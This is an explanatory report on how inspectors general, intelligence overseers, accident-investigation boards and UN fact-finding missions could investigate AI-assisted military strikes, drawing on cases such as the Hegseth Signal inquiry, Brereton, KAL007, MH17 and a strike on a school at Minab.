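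The Defense Department's inspector general has a broad right to the department's records. Section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code also lets the office subpoena witnesses other than federal employees, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. After an AI-involved incident, the inspector general could compel an engineer at Palantir to testify. To question an officer or the defense secretary, the office has to rely on the department's rules about cooperation.

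The same section lets the defense secretary forbid the inspector general to start or finish an inquiry, see the information it needs or issue a subpoena, if the secretary determines that national security requires it. This power applies where investigators need access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Almost any inquiry into an AI-assisted strike would qualify. The inspector general then has 30 days to notify committees of both houses of Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to give them the reasons. The section does not let Congress overrule the secretary or require anyone to tell the public.

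Employees of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's other main intelligence agencies may also take an "urgent concern" involving secret information to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head must then pass it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. An analyst who knew why the Minab record was never corrected could plausibly use this route without leaking anything.

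### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon, according to Government Executive (2025). The White House sent each a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Trump had not given Congress the 30 days' notice or the "detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Law & Crime) that the law has required since 2022.

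Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm, because the president could give proper notice and remove them again. She postponed ruling on their remaining claims until the Supreme Court decided a related case, Trump v. Slaughter.

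On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The ruling does not automatically defeat the inspectors general's case, because the law they rely on only set conditions on how the president could remove them. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for judgment without a trial, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

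Even if the eight win, a future president could remove an inspector general who was a month away from publishing an unwelcome report, provided he sent Congress a letter first. The effect on the Pentagon's office is harder to judge. An acting official, Steven Stebbins, signed a report critical of the defense secretary in December 2025. Platte Moring took over later that month, after Senate confirmation. He had been deputy general counsel in the secretary's office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Platte Moring Sworn In as New DOW Inspector General*. Five months later, Moring's office reported that the Pentagon might be breaking the law on civilian harm. That is some evidence of independence, although a former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

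### The report on Hegseth's Signal messages

The report Stebbins signed shows how one inquiry can produce both a secret and a public version. On 15 March 2025, about two hours before American aircraft struck Houthi forces in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the strike times to a 19-member group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. One member was the editor of The Atlantic, which published the story. The two senior senators on the Armed Services Committee asked for an investigation on 26 March, and the inspector general's office finished it on 2 December. Two days later the office released a redacted version of the report (McBrien, 2025, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth’s Signal Use*).

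The original was classified SECRET and closed to foreign nationals. Each paragraph had its own classification mark, so officials could black out the secret passages and release the rest. The public version shows that Hegseth phoned CENTCOM's commander nine minutes before he sent the message, but not what they discussed.

More usefully, readers can check the main reasoning, which is about where Hegseth's details came from. CENTCOM's commander had emailed a secret briefing the night before the attack and an update with changed strike times shortly before it. The chat matched the times in the earlier email and repeated one of its phrases word for word, so investigators concluded that the earlier email was the source. Readers don't need to see the contents of the update to check this.

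The DoD Inspector General (2025) concluded that some of what Hegseth sent matched information that CENTCOM had classified as secret. Because a defense secretary may declassify his department's information, the inspector general did not find that he had disclosed secrets unlawfully. The inspector general did find that he had broken the rules against using a personal phone and an unapproved app for official business, and that he and his office had failed to keep the messages as federal records.

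The office had much less access than its legal powers suggest. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement four months after the senators' request. His staff would not hand over the phone and supplied only a partial copy of the chat, because the app had already deleted some messages. The department held a fuller copy, assembled for a court case, but refused to share it because the department had not created the record. The investigators had to rely on a magazine's transcript, even though they were cleared to read secret war plans. A department could use the same argument to withhold an AI model or log that belongs to a supplier.

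The office made only one recommendation in this report, that CENTCOM check how it marks classified paragraphs, and closed it before publication. A companion report called for better training of senior officials. Hegseth's spokesman called the result a "TOTAL exoneration", but Defense One quoted findings that contradicted him. Without the public version, nobody outside government could have checked his claim.

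### The Brereton inquiry

In 2016 the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, a statutory office outside the chain of command, appointed Paul Brereton to investigate rumours that Australian special forces had murdered prisoners and civilians in Afghanistan. Brereton was a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal and a major general in the army reserve.

Over four years, Brereton's team interviewed 423 witnesses and examined more than 20,000 documents and 25,000 images. In November 2020, he reported credible information that soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two others. He implicated 25 current or former soldiers, as principals or accessories, and recommended that police investigate 19 people. He concluded that none of the killings was a disputable decision made in the heat of battle.

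Witnesses in Afghanistan corrected the military's records, whereas in the 1988 Vincennes case the ship's tapes had corrected the witnesses. Soldiers had placed weapons or radios beside bodies so that photographs would show dead fighters, and patrol reports had described killings in stock phrases that made them sound lawful. Earlier military inquiries had accepted those accounts and discounted complaints from Afghan villagers, and an investigator who relied only on the files would have done the same. If the military later used such photographs to train a recognition model, the model would learn to label unarmed people as fighters.

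Brereton could compel soldiers to answer questions even when the answers incriminated them, but prosecutors could not use those answers against them. This helped him learn the truth but made punishment harder. In January 2021 the government set up a separate Office of the Special Investigator, whose staff had to build criminal cases without the compelled testimony. Police charged the first soldier with murder in March 2023. By the end of 2025 no soldier had been convicted of any of the killings, though David McBride, a military lawyer who had leaked classified files to journalists, had gone to prison.

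The defence force published Brereton's report within two weeks, with the part on individual incidents blacked out. The redactions protected future trials, but Afghan families could not tell from the published version whether a missing relative was among the 39. Brereton had recommended compensating the families without waiting for convictions, but the government did not set up a scheme until 2024. That year the defence minister also withdrew medals from some officers who had held command.

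### Harm that the victim cannot see

When someone is killed, relatives at least know that something happened. People whom an intelligence agency wrongly scores, watches or lists may never find out, or may learn that something is wrong but not why.

In 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The government resisted her lawsuit for years, citing secrecy. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him. In 2014 a judge ordered the government to correct its records. No AI was involved, but an automated match against a false record would spread the error in the same way, probably to more people.

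Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, had a name similar to that of a man investigators had linked to the hijackers of 11 September 2001. In January 2004 the CIA flew him from Macedonia to a secret prison in Afghanistan and held him for about four months. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it would have exposed state secrets. The CIA's inspector general, who had access to the files, concluded in a 2007 report that the agency had lacked sufficient grounds to hold him. A redacted version of the report appeared in 2016.

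Victims like these seldom know enough to complain, so someone with access has to look for the errors unprompted. Four countries have organised this in different ways.

| Country | Before an agency acts | Afterwards | Duty to tell the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Judges at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) must approve the most intrusive warrants | IPCO inspects agencies and investigates errors | For serious errors, if telling them is in the public interest |
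| Canada | An Intelligence Commissioner approves some authorisations | The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency reviews any national-security activity and hears complaints | No general duty |
| Australia | No approval by the overseer | The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security inspects agencies, hears complaints and can compel testimony | No general duty |
| Netherlands | A commission, the TIB, can block the use of the strongest powers | A second body, the CTIVD, reviews lawfulness, rules on complaints and can halt some cyber operations | The services must consider it five years after using certain powers |

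The Dutch bodies have the most power to make an agency stop. Canada's review agency has the widest remit, because it can follow one case through several departments. Australia's inspector-general can compel staff to answer questions but can only recommend a remedy. All four bodies look mainly at how agencies collect and use information, and none was designed to examine airstrikes. They could therefore examine the score that put an aid worker under suspicion more easily than a military commander's decision to act on it.

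### Britain's rule on serious errors

Section 231 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 comes closest to giving people a right to be told about errors that harmed them. Public authorities report errors to the Commissioner, a senior judge, who decides whether each one was "serious", meaning that it caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned. A breach of that person's human rights is not enough by itself. If the error was serious, the Commissioner invites the authority responsible to comment. He then weighs the public interest in telling the person against any damage to national security, the fight against serious crime, the country's economic well-being or the work of the intelligence services. If he decides to tell the person, he must also explain how to apply to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that can hear secret evidence. Otherwise, the section forbids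 him to tell them.

In a typical serious error, police investigating the upload of indecent images ask a telecoms company who was using an internet address at a given minute, somebody mistypes a digit or the time, and officers search an innocent family's home. *Report published on use of covert powers* (Jacques, 2022) summarised the Commissioner's figures for 2020, which included 29 serious-error investigations. Four of these involved significant harm, and all four concerned identifying the customer behind an internet address.

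In *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers*, McNamara (2019) counted 24 serious errors and eight notifications for 2017. He praised the Investigatory Powers Commissioner for publishing more about his investigations than the law required, but noted that it was still unclear whether the other errors did too little harm to justify a notification or whether the victims weren't told for security reasons. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office acknowledged that in most cases the person affected does not know that an error has affected their privacy.

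These numbers are small compared with the just under 360,000 authorisations that public authorities obtained in 2023. Errors may be rare, or authorities may mainly notice the ones that send police to the wrong address. In its report for 2019, IPCO included among potentially serious cases those where an authority had already acted against someone, for example by naming them to another authority as a suspect, visiting them or searching their home. An error in a secret risk score that quietly led to a visa refusal would be much harder to notice.

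The definition of an error also fits AI poorly. A "relevant error" is a failure to comply with legal requirements on the use of investigatory powers. If an agency lawfully collects an aid worker's phone records, lawfully runs them through a model and wrongly concludes that she is a courier, it may have broken no requirement. The Commissioner would then have no relevant error to notify her about, however much the conclusion harmed her.

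### What overseers have published about AI

Since 2025 overseers have announced more reviews of AI than they have published. Canada's review agency began a study in early 2026 of how security agencies define, use and govern AI. Before the war with Iran, the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency opened a joint evaluation of how well that agency had integrated Maven into its work, according to DefenseScoop. In May 2026 the Pentagon inspector general's office opened an evaluation of how US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects and approves targets. In June it began a check on earlier AI recommendations, according to its memorandum *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026).

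As announced, these projects concern programmes and procedures, and they could reveal a weakness that contributes to many strikes. But an evaluator could assess whether an agency has integrated Maven effectively without examining why Maven proposed a particular school as a target.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a Technology Advisory Panel of outside experts. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* (2025) has one chapter on technology and another for the panel's own report. Together they fill about five of the document's roughly 100 pages, compared with eleven on errors and breaches, which leaves little room for detail about any one system.

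Advice is also different from testing. None of the bodies in the table is publicly known to have rerun an agency's model on the inputs from a disputed case. Doing so takes engineers with the right clearances, a secure computer and a copy of the model. An overseer without such staff can still read the logs and question the analysts, but would have to rely on tests run by the agency or its supplier to find out whether the software changed the outcome.

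### How the model does on the six tests

Access to secrets let Brereton and the CIA's inspector general reconstruct events that no journalist or court could have established alone. The Signal inquiry shows that this access depends on the cooperation of senior officials. It is also limited across borders. In 2018 the overseers of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland jointly warned that intelligence services exchange data internationally while each overseer can examine only its own country's side. If an ally's software produced the faulty score, the national overseer may see the score but not the software.

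Inspectors general have good independence from field commanders but less from the government. A CENTCOM general cannot dismiss the Pentagon's inspector general, but the president can, and the defense secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on operations. Minab would be hard to investigate under this arrangement because the inspector general would have to examine Hegseth's staff cuts and could do so only if Hegseth allowed it.

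Narrow mandates leave gaps even without interference. The senators had asked how the Pentagon's messaging policies differed from those of the White House and the intelligence agencies, and the inspector general could not answer because his authority covers only the Pentagon. In May 2026 Moring became lead inspector general for the whole war with Iran, a role required by law according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general leading comprehensive government-wide oversight of Iran war* (2026). His first quarterly report, *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), has sections on costs, munitions, damaged facilities, diplomacy and American casualties (seven killed in action and 417 wounded by the end of June), but its table of contents has no heading for Iranian civilians.

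Publication is slow, and in Britain it has become slower. Going by the dates on IPCO's *Annual Reports* page, the report on 2019 came out less than twelve months after the year ended, and the report on 2023 nearly seventeen months after. Writing the reports probably does not account for most of this time, since the Commissioner sent the 2024 report to the Prime Minister within seven months of the end of that year. The Signal report took eight months and Brereton's more than four years. The el-Masri report reached the public nine years after it was completed. Militaries update their targeting software at far shorter intervals, so a finding may describe a version no longer in use.

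Inspectors general depend on others to impose consequences. They can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but otherwise they mostly make recommendations. When the Pentagon's policy chief refused to draw up a plan for complying with the civilian-harm laws, the inspector general could only mark the recommendation "unresolved" and ask again. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* argued that lawmakers should step in. Its headline referred to "violations", but the inspector general's office had written only that the department "may not comply". Lawmakers who want to act on the report will first have to establish for themselves whether the Pentagon has broken the law.

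## Could a safety board investigate military AI?

An inspector general investigating an AI-assisted strike will mostly ask whether somebody broke a rule. An accident board explains why a disaster happened, even if everybody followed the rules, so that people can prevent the next one. Air-accident boards do this well, and several researchers have proposed similar boards for AI. Investigating military AI this way would be harder, because the state that would have to open its files is often the one that fired the weapon.

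### How a civil accident board works

The international rules for investigating air accidents are in *Annex 13* (2010) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. Under these rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and the investigation must be separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. The country where the aircraft came down normally leads. Its investigators are entitled to the wreckage, the flight recorders and all other relevant material, and no other authority may direct how they work.

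The countries that registered, designed, built and operated the aircraft can each send a representative, and the manufacturer can propose engineers to advise them. These engineers know the aircraft best but may have the most to lose, so they work under the lead investigator's control and are not allowed to reveal findings without consent. Participants have 60 days to comment on the draft report. If the lead country rejects a comment, the country that made it can have it appended to the report.

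The final report should be public within twelve months if possible. If it isn't, the investigators must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash. A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to report what it has done, or to explain why it will do nothing.

Accident boards have already investigated AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was a party to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inquiry, and its engineers helped the NTSB obtain the car's logs. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept relabelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The NTSB named the probable cause as the inattention of the safety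 driver, who was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety planning and its failure to guard against drivers growing complacent about automation as contributing factors. It put the factual evidence in a public file. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged only the driver.

The NTSB can also investigate collisions between military and civil aircraft. In January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. NTSB (2026) told Congress that its final report on the collision contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and welcomed a bill that would require the Defense Department and others to act. The board needed the bill because it cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations.

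### Why witnesses talk to safety investigators

Suppose an analyst clicked past a warning that a target record was old. If she testifies under oath with her career at stake, she will probably say that she followed procedure. If investigators promise to use her words only for safety, she may add that the warning appears on nine targets out of ten and that everybody on her shift dismisses it, and the military needs that information to fix the problem.

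Annex 13 bars investigators from releasing witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation, unless the judicial authorities decide that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future inquiries. Because the rule protects only these records, police can still collect their own evidence and charge the witness.

Most of the evidence that such promises work comes from the people who make them. The best independent evidence is a confidential reporting system that NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and the system now receives about 100,000 reports a year. This shows that people report more when they are protected, but not that a frightened officer will tell the whole truth about a strike that killed children.

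### The American military's two tracks

The US military has used this approach for decades, alongside a second investigation for other purposes. On 9 October 1973 the engine of an Air Force F-106B failed in flight, and the pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, was severely injured when he ejected. The Air Force held two investigations, as its regulations required.

| | Safety investigation | Accident (or "collateral") investigation |
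|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only to prevent accidents | To preserve evidence for lawsuits, discipline and any other use |
| Witnesses | Unsworn, with a promise that their statements will serve only safety | Under oath, with the safeguards of a formal hearing |
| What the public can see | Some factual material | The whole record |

Hoover sued the makers of his ejection equipment. Two of the makers wanted the unsworn statements that he and the airman who maintained his parachute had given to the safety investigators. A 1963 ruling prevented them from getting the statements through the lawsuit, so they filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Air Force, reasoning that Congress had not meant the Act to be used to get around the protections that apply in lawsuits.

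The Court assumed the statements were privileged, because the companies had largely conceded it, and never decided whether the secrecy was justified. The main defence of the privilege in the case is an affidavit by the general in charge of Air Force safety investigations. He wrote that his investigators could not subpoena witnesses and had to rely on promises of confidentiality, and that much of what they heard was speculation, opinion and personal criticism. He was defending his own programme, but the argument is plausible, because people rarely volunteer a guess about a colleague's mistake if it may be read out in court.

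The public gets a sworn, open record of each accident and, if the general was right, fewer accidents, but it doesn't see the safety investigation's franker account. *The DoD Safety Privilege*, an article in the Air Force safety magazine *The Mobility Forum*, reports that courts have confirmed that the privilege also covers the investigators' analysis, findings and recommendations. Suppose a safety board found that a targeting display hid its warnings, while the accident investigation of the same strike found that an operator was careless. Outsiders would read only the second finding and could not check whether anyone had redesigned the display.

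The reason for the privilege does not apply to most evidence about AI. The Air Force regulation that applied in Hoover's case allowed the release of "nonpersonal evidence" such as maintenance records and examinations of wreckage. A model's version history, its settings and the results of a replay test are the modern equivalents. Publishing them does not change them, so a military needs another reason to withhold them, such as protecting sources and methods. Recordings of what an officer typed or clicked are closer to a cockpit voice recording and may deserve some protection.

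### Korean Air 007: nine years without the recorders

The model works badly when the state leading the investigation does not want the truth to come out. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over the Kamchatka Peninsula and Sakhalin Island. All 269 people on board died. Soviet diplomats argued that the Chicago Convention gave the investigation to the country where the incident had occurred. Martynov (1992), in *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, a review of the archives for the Russian foreign ministry, quoted the Soviet government's orders to its ICAO delegation to "categorically reject" any ICAO investigation, including of technical aspects. Soviet divers salvaged both flight recorders that autumn, but the government hid them, and officials answered most later requests by saying they had no more information.

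ICAO investigated without the recorders and could only list hypotheses about why the airliner had left its route. In 1984 its air navigation commission found no evidence in radio records that the Soviet side had tried to identify the aircraft, according to NZPA-Reuter's *No bid to identify plane—claim*.

Investigators saw the evidence only after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U.S.* in The Moscow Times reported that in October 1992 President Boris Yeltsin gave transcripts to American and Korean delegations and regretted that his country "did not tell the truth about what happened". ICAO reopened its inquiry that December. South Korea had received only the recorders' armoured containers and a copy of the voice tape, but on 8 January 1993 Russian officials handed the original tapes to ICAO in Paris, where French specialists read them.

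The tapes showed that the autopilot had held a constant magnetic heading from soon after take-off until the attack. The crew had not noticed that it wasn't following the navigation system, and did not know that they were off course or that a fighter was behind them. ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* established that the Soviet ground controllers had assumed the airliner was an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. An RC-135 had been flying near the airliner off Kamchatka. The controllers took the 747's climb for evasive action, according to a summary of the report in BAAA, an online accident archive. Nobody tried to call the crew on the distress frequency. The controllers had some doubts about the aircraft's identity, but it was about to leave Soviet airspace and they were short of time.

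An earlier identification that carried over to the wrong object, ambiguous behaviour that seemed to confirm it, and a deadline could all occur in an incident involving AI. The tapes also made the official finding fairer to the Soviet side. The 1984 commission had found no attempt to identify the aircraft. The 1993 investigators concluded only that the efforts had not been exhaustive. They recorded that the fighter pilot had flashed his lights and fired his cannon, although they could not tell whether the crew could have seen either.

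The new report did not settle the argument. The investigators never met the pilot who fired. A British telegram, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), describes a closed meeting at which Russia, Korea, Japan and the United States accepted the facts and the analysis, but Russia and Korea disputed different parts of the conclusions. ICAO's council published the report without endorsing it. The report did give the relatives an account based on the aircraft's own records, ten years after the shootdown.

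### The Dutch Safety Board and MH17

Ukraine had more reason to cooperate. Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) crashed on 17 July 2014 in territory that Ukraine was fighting to recover from pro-Russian separatists. All 298 people on board died, most of them Dutch. Ukraine could have led the investigation, but the Dutch Safety Board's *Crash MH17, 17 July 2014* records that Ukraine delegated it to the board under a written agreement. Russia, the United States, Malaysia and several other countries contributed to the international team.

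The board reported in October 2015 that a warhead from a Buk anti-aircraft missile had destroyed the aircraft, and that the missile was launched from somewhere within an area of 320 square kilometres. It did not consider who had fired the missile. Its chairman, Tjibbe Joustra, said that finding the exact launch site would take more forensic work and was outside the board's mandate, according to NL Times' *MH17* (2015). Criminal investigators took up both questions, relying partly on intelligence, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence.

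The safety report answered a question that the criminal trial did not have to, which was why an airliner was flying over a war, though it would have disappointed a relative who wanted only a culprit. No state or international authority explicitly warned of a risk to civil aviation between April 2014, when the fighting spread into the airspace, and the crash. The board recommended that ICAO require states in conflict to publish specific warnings early, according to AIN's *Dutch Safety Board Blames ICAO, States for MH17 Failures* (2015).

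The board also used secret files without reading them. It wanted to know what the Dutch intelligence services had known about the danger before the crash, so it asked the responsible ministers to put the question to the CTIVD, the committee that oversees those services and has access to their files. CTIVD (2015) examined what information the services had held, what legal duty they had to share it, and how they exchanged it with airlines. The committee published its report on the same day as the board's. A board investigating a strike could do the same with an intercept that its own members are not allowed to see. Readers would still have to trust the oversight committee, and the arrangement works only in countries where such a body is independent.

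In April 2026 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Dutch government did not have to give journalists cabinet minutes and internal reports from the days after the MH17 crash, according to Dutch News' *Government can keep MH17 cabinet papers secret, court rules* (2026).

International rules still don't require states to do what Ukraine did voluntarily. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that crashes in conflict zones, or with links to intelligence and defence, make up a disproportionate share of investigations that never produce a full public report. In March 2026 ICAO amended Annex 13 to address such cases. In new guidance, it suggests that a state with a conflict of interest delegate the investigation or invite ICAO or third countries to observe it. ICAO also revised a standard to make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence. The changes apply from November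 2028, and a state can still decline to delegate.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Computer security has some of the same difficulties as military AI, including secret intelligence, private suppliers and failures that leave no wreckage. In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board under the Department of Homeland Security, modeled on the NTSB. Its members, who kept their regular jobs, were private experts and government officials, including some from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. The board could not subpoena anyone, and it could review incidents on private and civilian government networks but not military ones.

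Its best work was an April 2024 report on how Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials in 2023. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the credentials that open an account. The board concluded that the intrusion should never have happened and that a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft had made it possible. Microsoft cooperated but could not explain how the hackers got the key. It had published a likely explanation in September 2023, and corrected it in March 2024 only after repeated questions from the board. In June 2024 Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

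The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs. Customers on cheaper contracts would have had no record to check. A military that buys a targeting system without paying to keep its logs would also lack that record.

So a board without compulsory powers can correct a powerful company's account if the company cooperates. The board's weakness was its dependence on the executive branch. The order that led to its creation told it to review the Russian SolarWinds hacking campaign first, which had reached several federal agencies, but it never published that review. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had entered nine American telecommunications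 companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* called the board one of the few bright spots at the department's cyber agency. A letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) urged the new secretary to reinstate the committees' members or quickly appoint qualified replacements.

Establishing the board by statute might have helped, though perhaps not enough. Members of the NTSB serve fixed terms set by statute, yet President Trump removed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission will make such removals harder to challenge.

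### Proposals for AI accident boards

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" in 2016, modeled on the NTSB. In 2024 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested adding an independent investigation agency to a national system for reporting AI incidents. In July 2026 METR called for independent inquiries into the most serious incidents at AI companies, a more modest proposal because the companies would invite the investigators.

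Britain has gone furthest in law, with its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 providing for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to reduce risk, without assigning blame. They will work on roads, as the NTSB did in Tempe. The American AI Safety and Security Board did not investigate accidents. It was a panel, largely of executives and officials, that advised on AI in critical infrastructure. Its members were dismissed along with the cyber board's, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

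None of these proposals would give investigators access to a classified targeting system. A proposal that did would have to settle who grants the engineers security clearance, whether the board can compel a supplier such as Palantir to take part, and who can overrule the board on what it publishes. Annex 13 avoids the questions of clearance and publication because airliner crashes seldom involve classified information.

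### Is a strike an accident?

The strongest reason to doubt that a safety board could investigate military AI is that a strike is a deliberate use of force against a chosen target. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, and Annex 13's definition of an accident excludes injuries inflicted by other people. Shooting down an airliner with a missile still counts as an accident because the definition separately includes serious damage to the aircraft, but firing a missile from an aircraft at a school does not.

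But an attacker may not hit what they intended to hit. The Soviet controllers intended to destroy a spy plane, and the 1993 findings explain why they believed they had found one. Such explanations can lead to remedies. After the 1983 investigation, ICAO amended its rules on intercepting civil aircraft and published a manual on interception. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, ICAO expanded that manual and added another on military activities that endanger airliners. Nobody can know how many shootdowns these documents prevented, and they did not prevent the shootdown of MH17.

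In a more recent case, in January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied it for three days, then led the Annex 13 investigation itself. Its investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher and not realigned it, so their display showed the airliner approaching from a direction about 107 degrees off the true one. That error is preventable, and any air force with similar equipment could learn from it. But Canada, which had lost many citizens, complained that the report offered little evidence and left deeper questions unanswered, such as why Iran had kept its airspace open. The investigators worked for the state that had fired, and few outsiders believed they had told the whole story.

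The Pentagon already applies this reasoning to its own troops. Its accident rules cover friendly fire, in which a crew deliberately shoots at people it has mistaken for the enemy. The mistake at Minab was of the same type, but it killed Iranian children.

Two other difficulties are more serious than the word "accident". An officer who ignored a warning may have committed a crime, and a confidential interview must not let the officer avoid an inquiry into it. The military's two tracks deal with this only if the second investigation takes place and its record is public. Recommendations can also help an enemy in a way that advice about an engine cannot, so a board might have to send some of them in secret and publish only that it had done so and whether the military had complied.

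No board could examine all of the thousands of strikes that US forces carried out in the first days against Iran. A board could follow Annex 13, which lets investigators set the extent of an inquiry according to the lessons they expect from it, and which treats a "serious incident" as differing from an accident only in its result. It could therefore begin with targets that reviewers removed at the last minute because somebody noticed a school or a clinic. The military would have less to fear from those files, and they would show how the software came to propose the building.

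## What can international fact-finding bodies establish without the state's files?

An accident board can do little without the records of the state that fired the weapon. A fact-finding mission appointed by an international organisation often has to work without them, and it usually cannot compel anyone to give evidence. In September 2026 a UN mission reported on the Minab school strike without any reply from the US government. It established which country's missiles hit the school and what the attackers had aimed at, but not who or what had chosen the building.

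### How a UN mission works

The Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, creates a fact-finding mission by passing a resolution. The resolution sets the mission's mandate, meaning the events and period it may investigate. The Council's president appoints the members, usually three independent experts who are not UN staff, and the UN human rights office provides investigators and lawyers.

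The mission that examined Minab originally had a different task. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Urges Iran to Withdraw Bill Criminalizing Contact*, the Council created it in November 2022 to investigate Iran's treatment of the protests that had begun that September, after Mahsa Amini died in custody. On 23 January 2026 the Council renewed the mandate because Iran was suppressing new protests. The United States and Israel attacked Iran five weeks later, so the three members (Sara Hossain of Bangladesh, Viviana Krsticevic of Argentina and Max du Plessis of South Africa) investigated both the Iranian government and the countries attacking it.

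A mission first writes to the governments concerned asking for documents, meetings and permission to visit, all of which they can refuse. It also interviews witnesses in confidence, often by phone or after they have left the country, and checks each account against the others. Specialists compare satellite images from before and after an attack, and identify weapons from fragments and the pattern of damage.

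Video needs the most care, because people can relabel old footage or generate fake footage. The usual manual is the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020. Investigators save each file with a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. They then check who posted the file, its technical data, and whether the scene matches a known place and time.

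The best-known Minab video, which appears to show a Tomahawk, came from Mehr, an Iranian news agency with an obvious reason to blame the United States, so its origin does little to show that it is authentic. But *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), from the activist site YAC News, reports that Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public sources, traced the camera's position to a construction site opposite the naval base. The footage shows the missile diving almost vertically into the compound. Human Rights Watch (2026) separately verified three other videos, which show smoke rising from several points in the compound. A forger would have had to make the Mehr video consistent with both the site and these videos.

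The mission's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran described in 2025 as the general practice of UN investigative bodies. Investigators meet it when a sensible observer who had seen the verified evidence would have good reason to reach the same conclusion. This is far below the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) use the same phrase when deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant. In 2010 the court's appeals chamber held that prosecutors at that stage need not show that guilt is the only reasonable conclusion. A mission can therefore meet the standard while an innocent explanation remains possible.

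### What the mission found at Minab

The mission interviewed 73 people (39 men, 32 women and two boys) for its September report, A/HRC/63/61. Much of the report concerns the Iranian government's killing, torture and execution of protesters, so only some of the interviews can have been about Minab. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reported that Iran did not answer nearly three dozen requests, and that the US government did not answer requests in June for information and meetings. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reported that the mission wrote to Washington three times.

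Iran also made it hard to reach witnesses. Amnesty International could not speak directly to survivors or victims' families because the authorities had shut down the internet on the day of the strike. It relied instead on people outside the country, including a teacher and a Minab resident. Iranian lawmakers were also considering a bill to punish contact with the UN mission. Witnesses in Minab would have risked little by blaming the Americans, but a lot by reporting military activity at the school. The mission found no evidence of such activity. Satellite images and the layout of the site support that finding, but nobody could freely check it on the ground.

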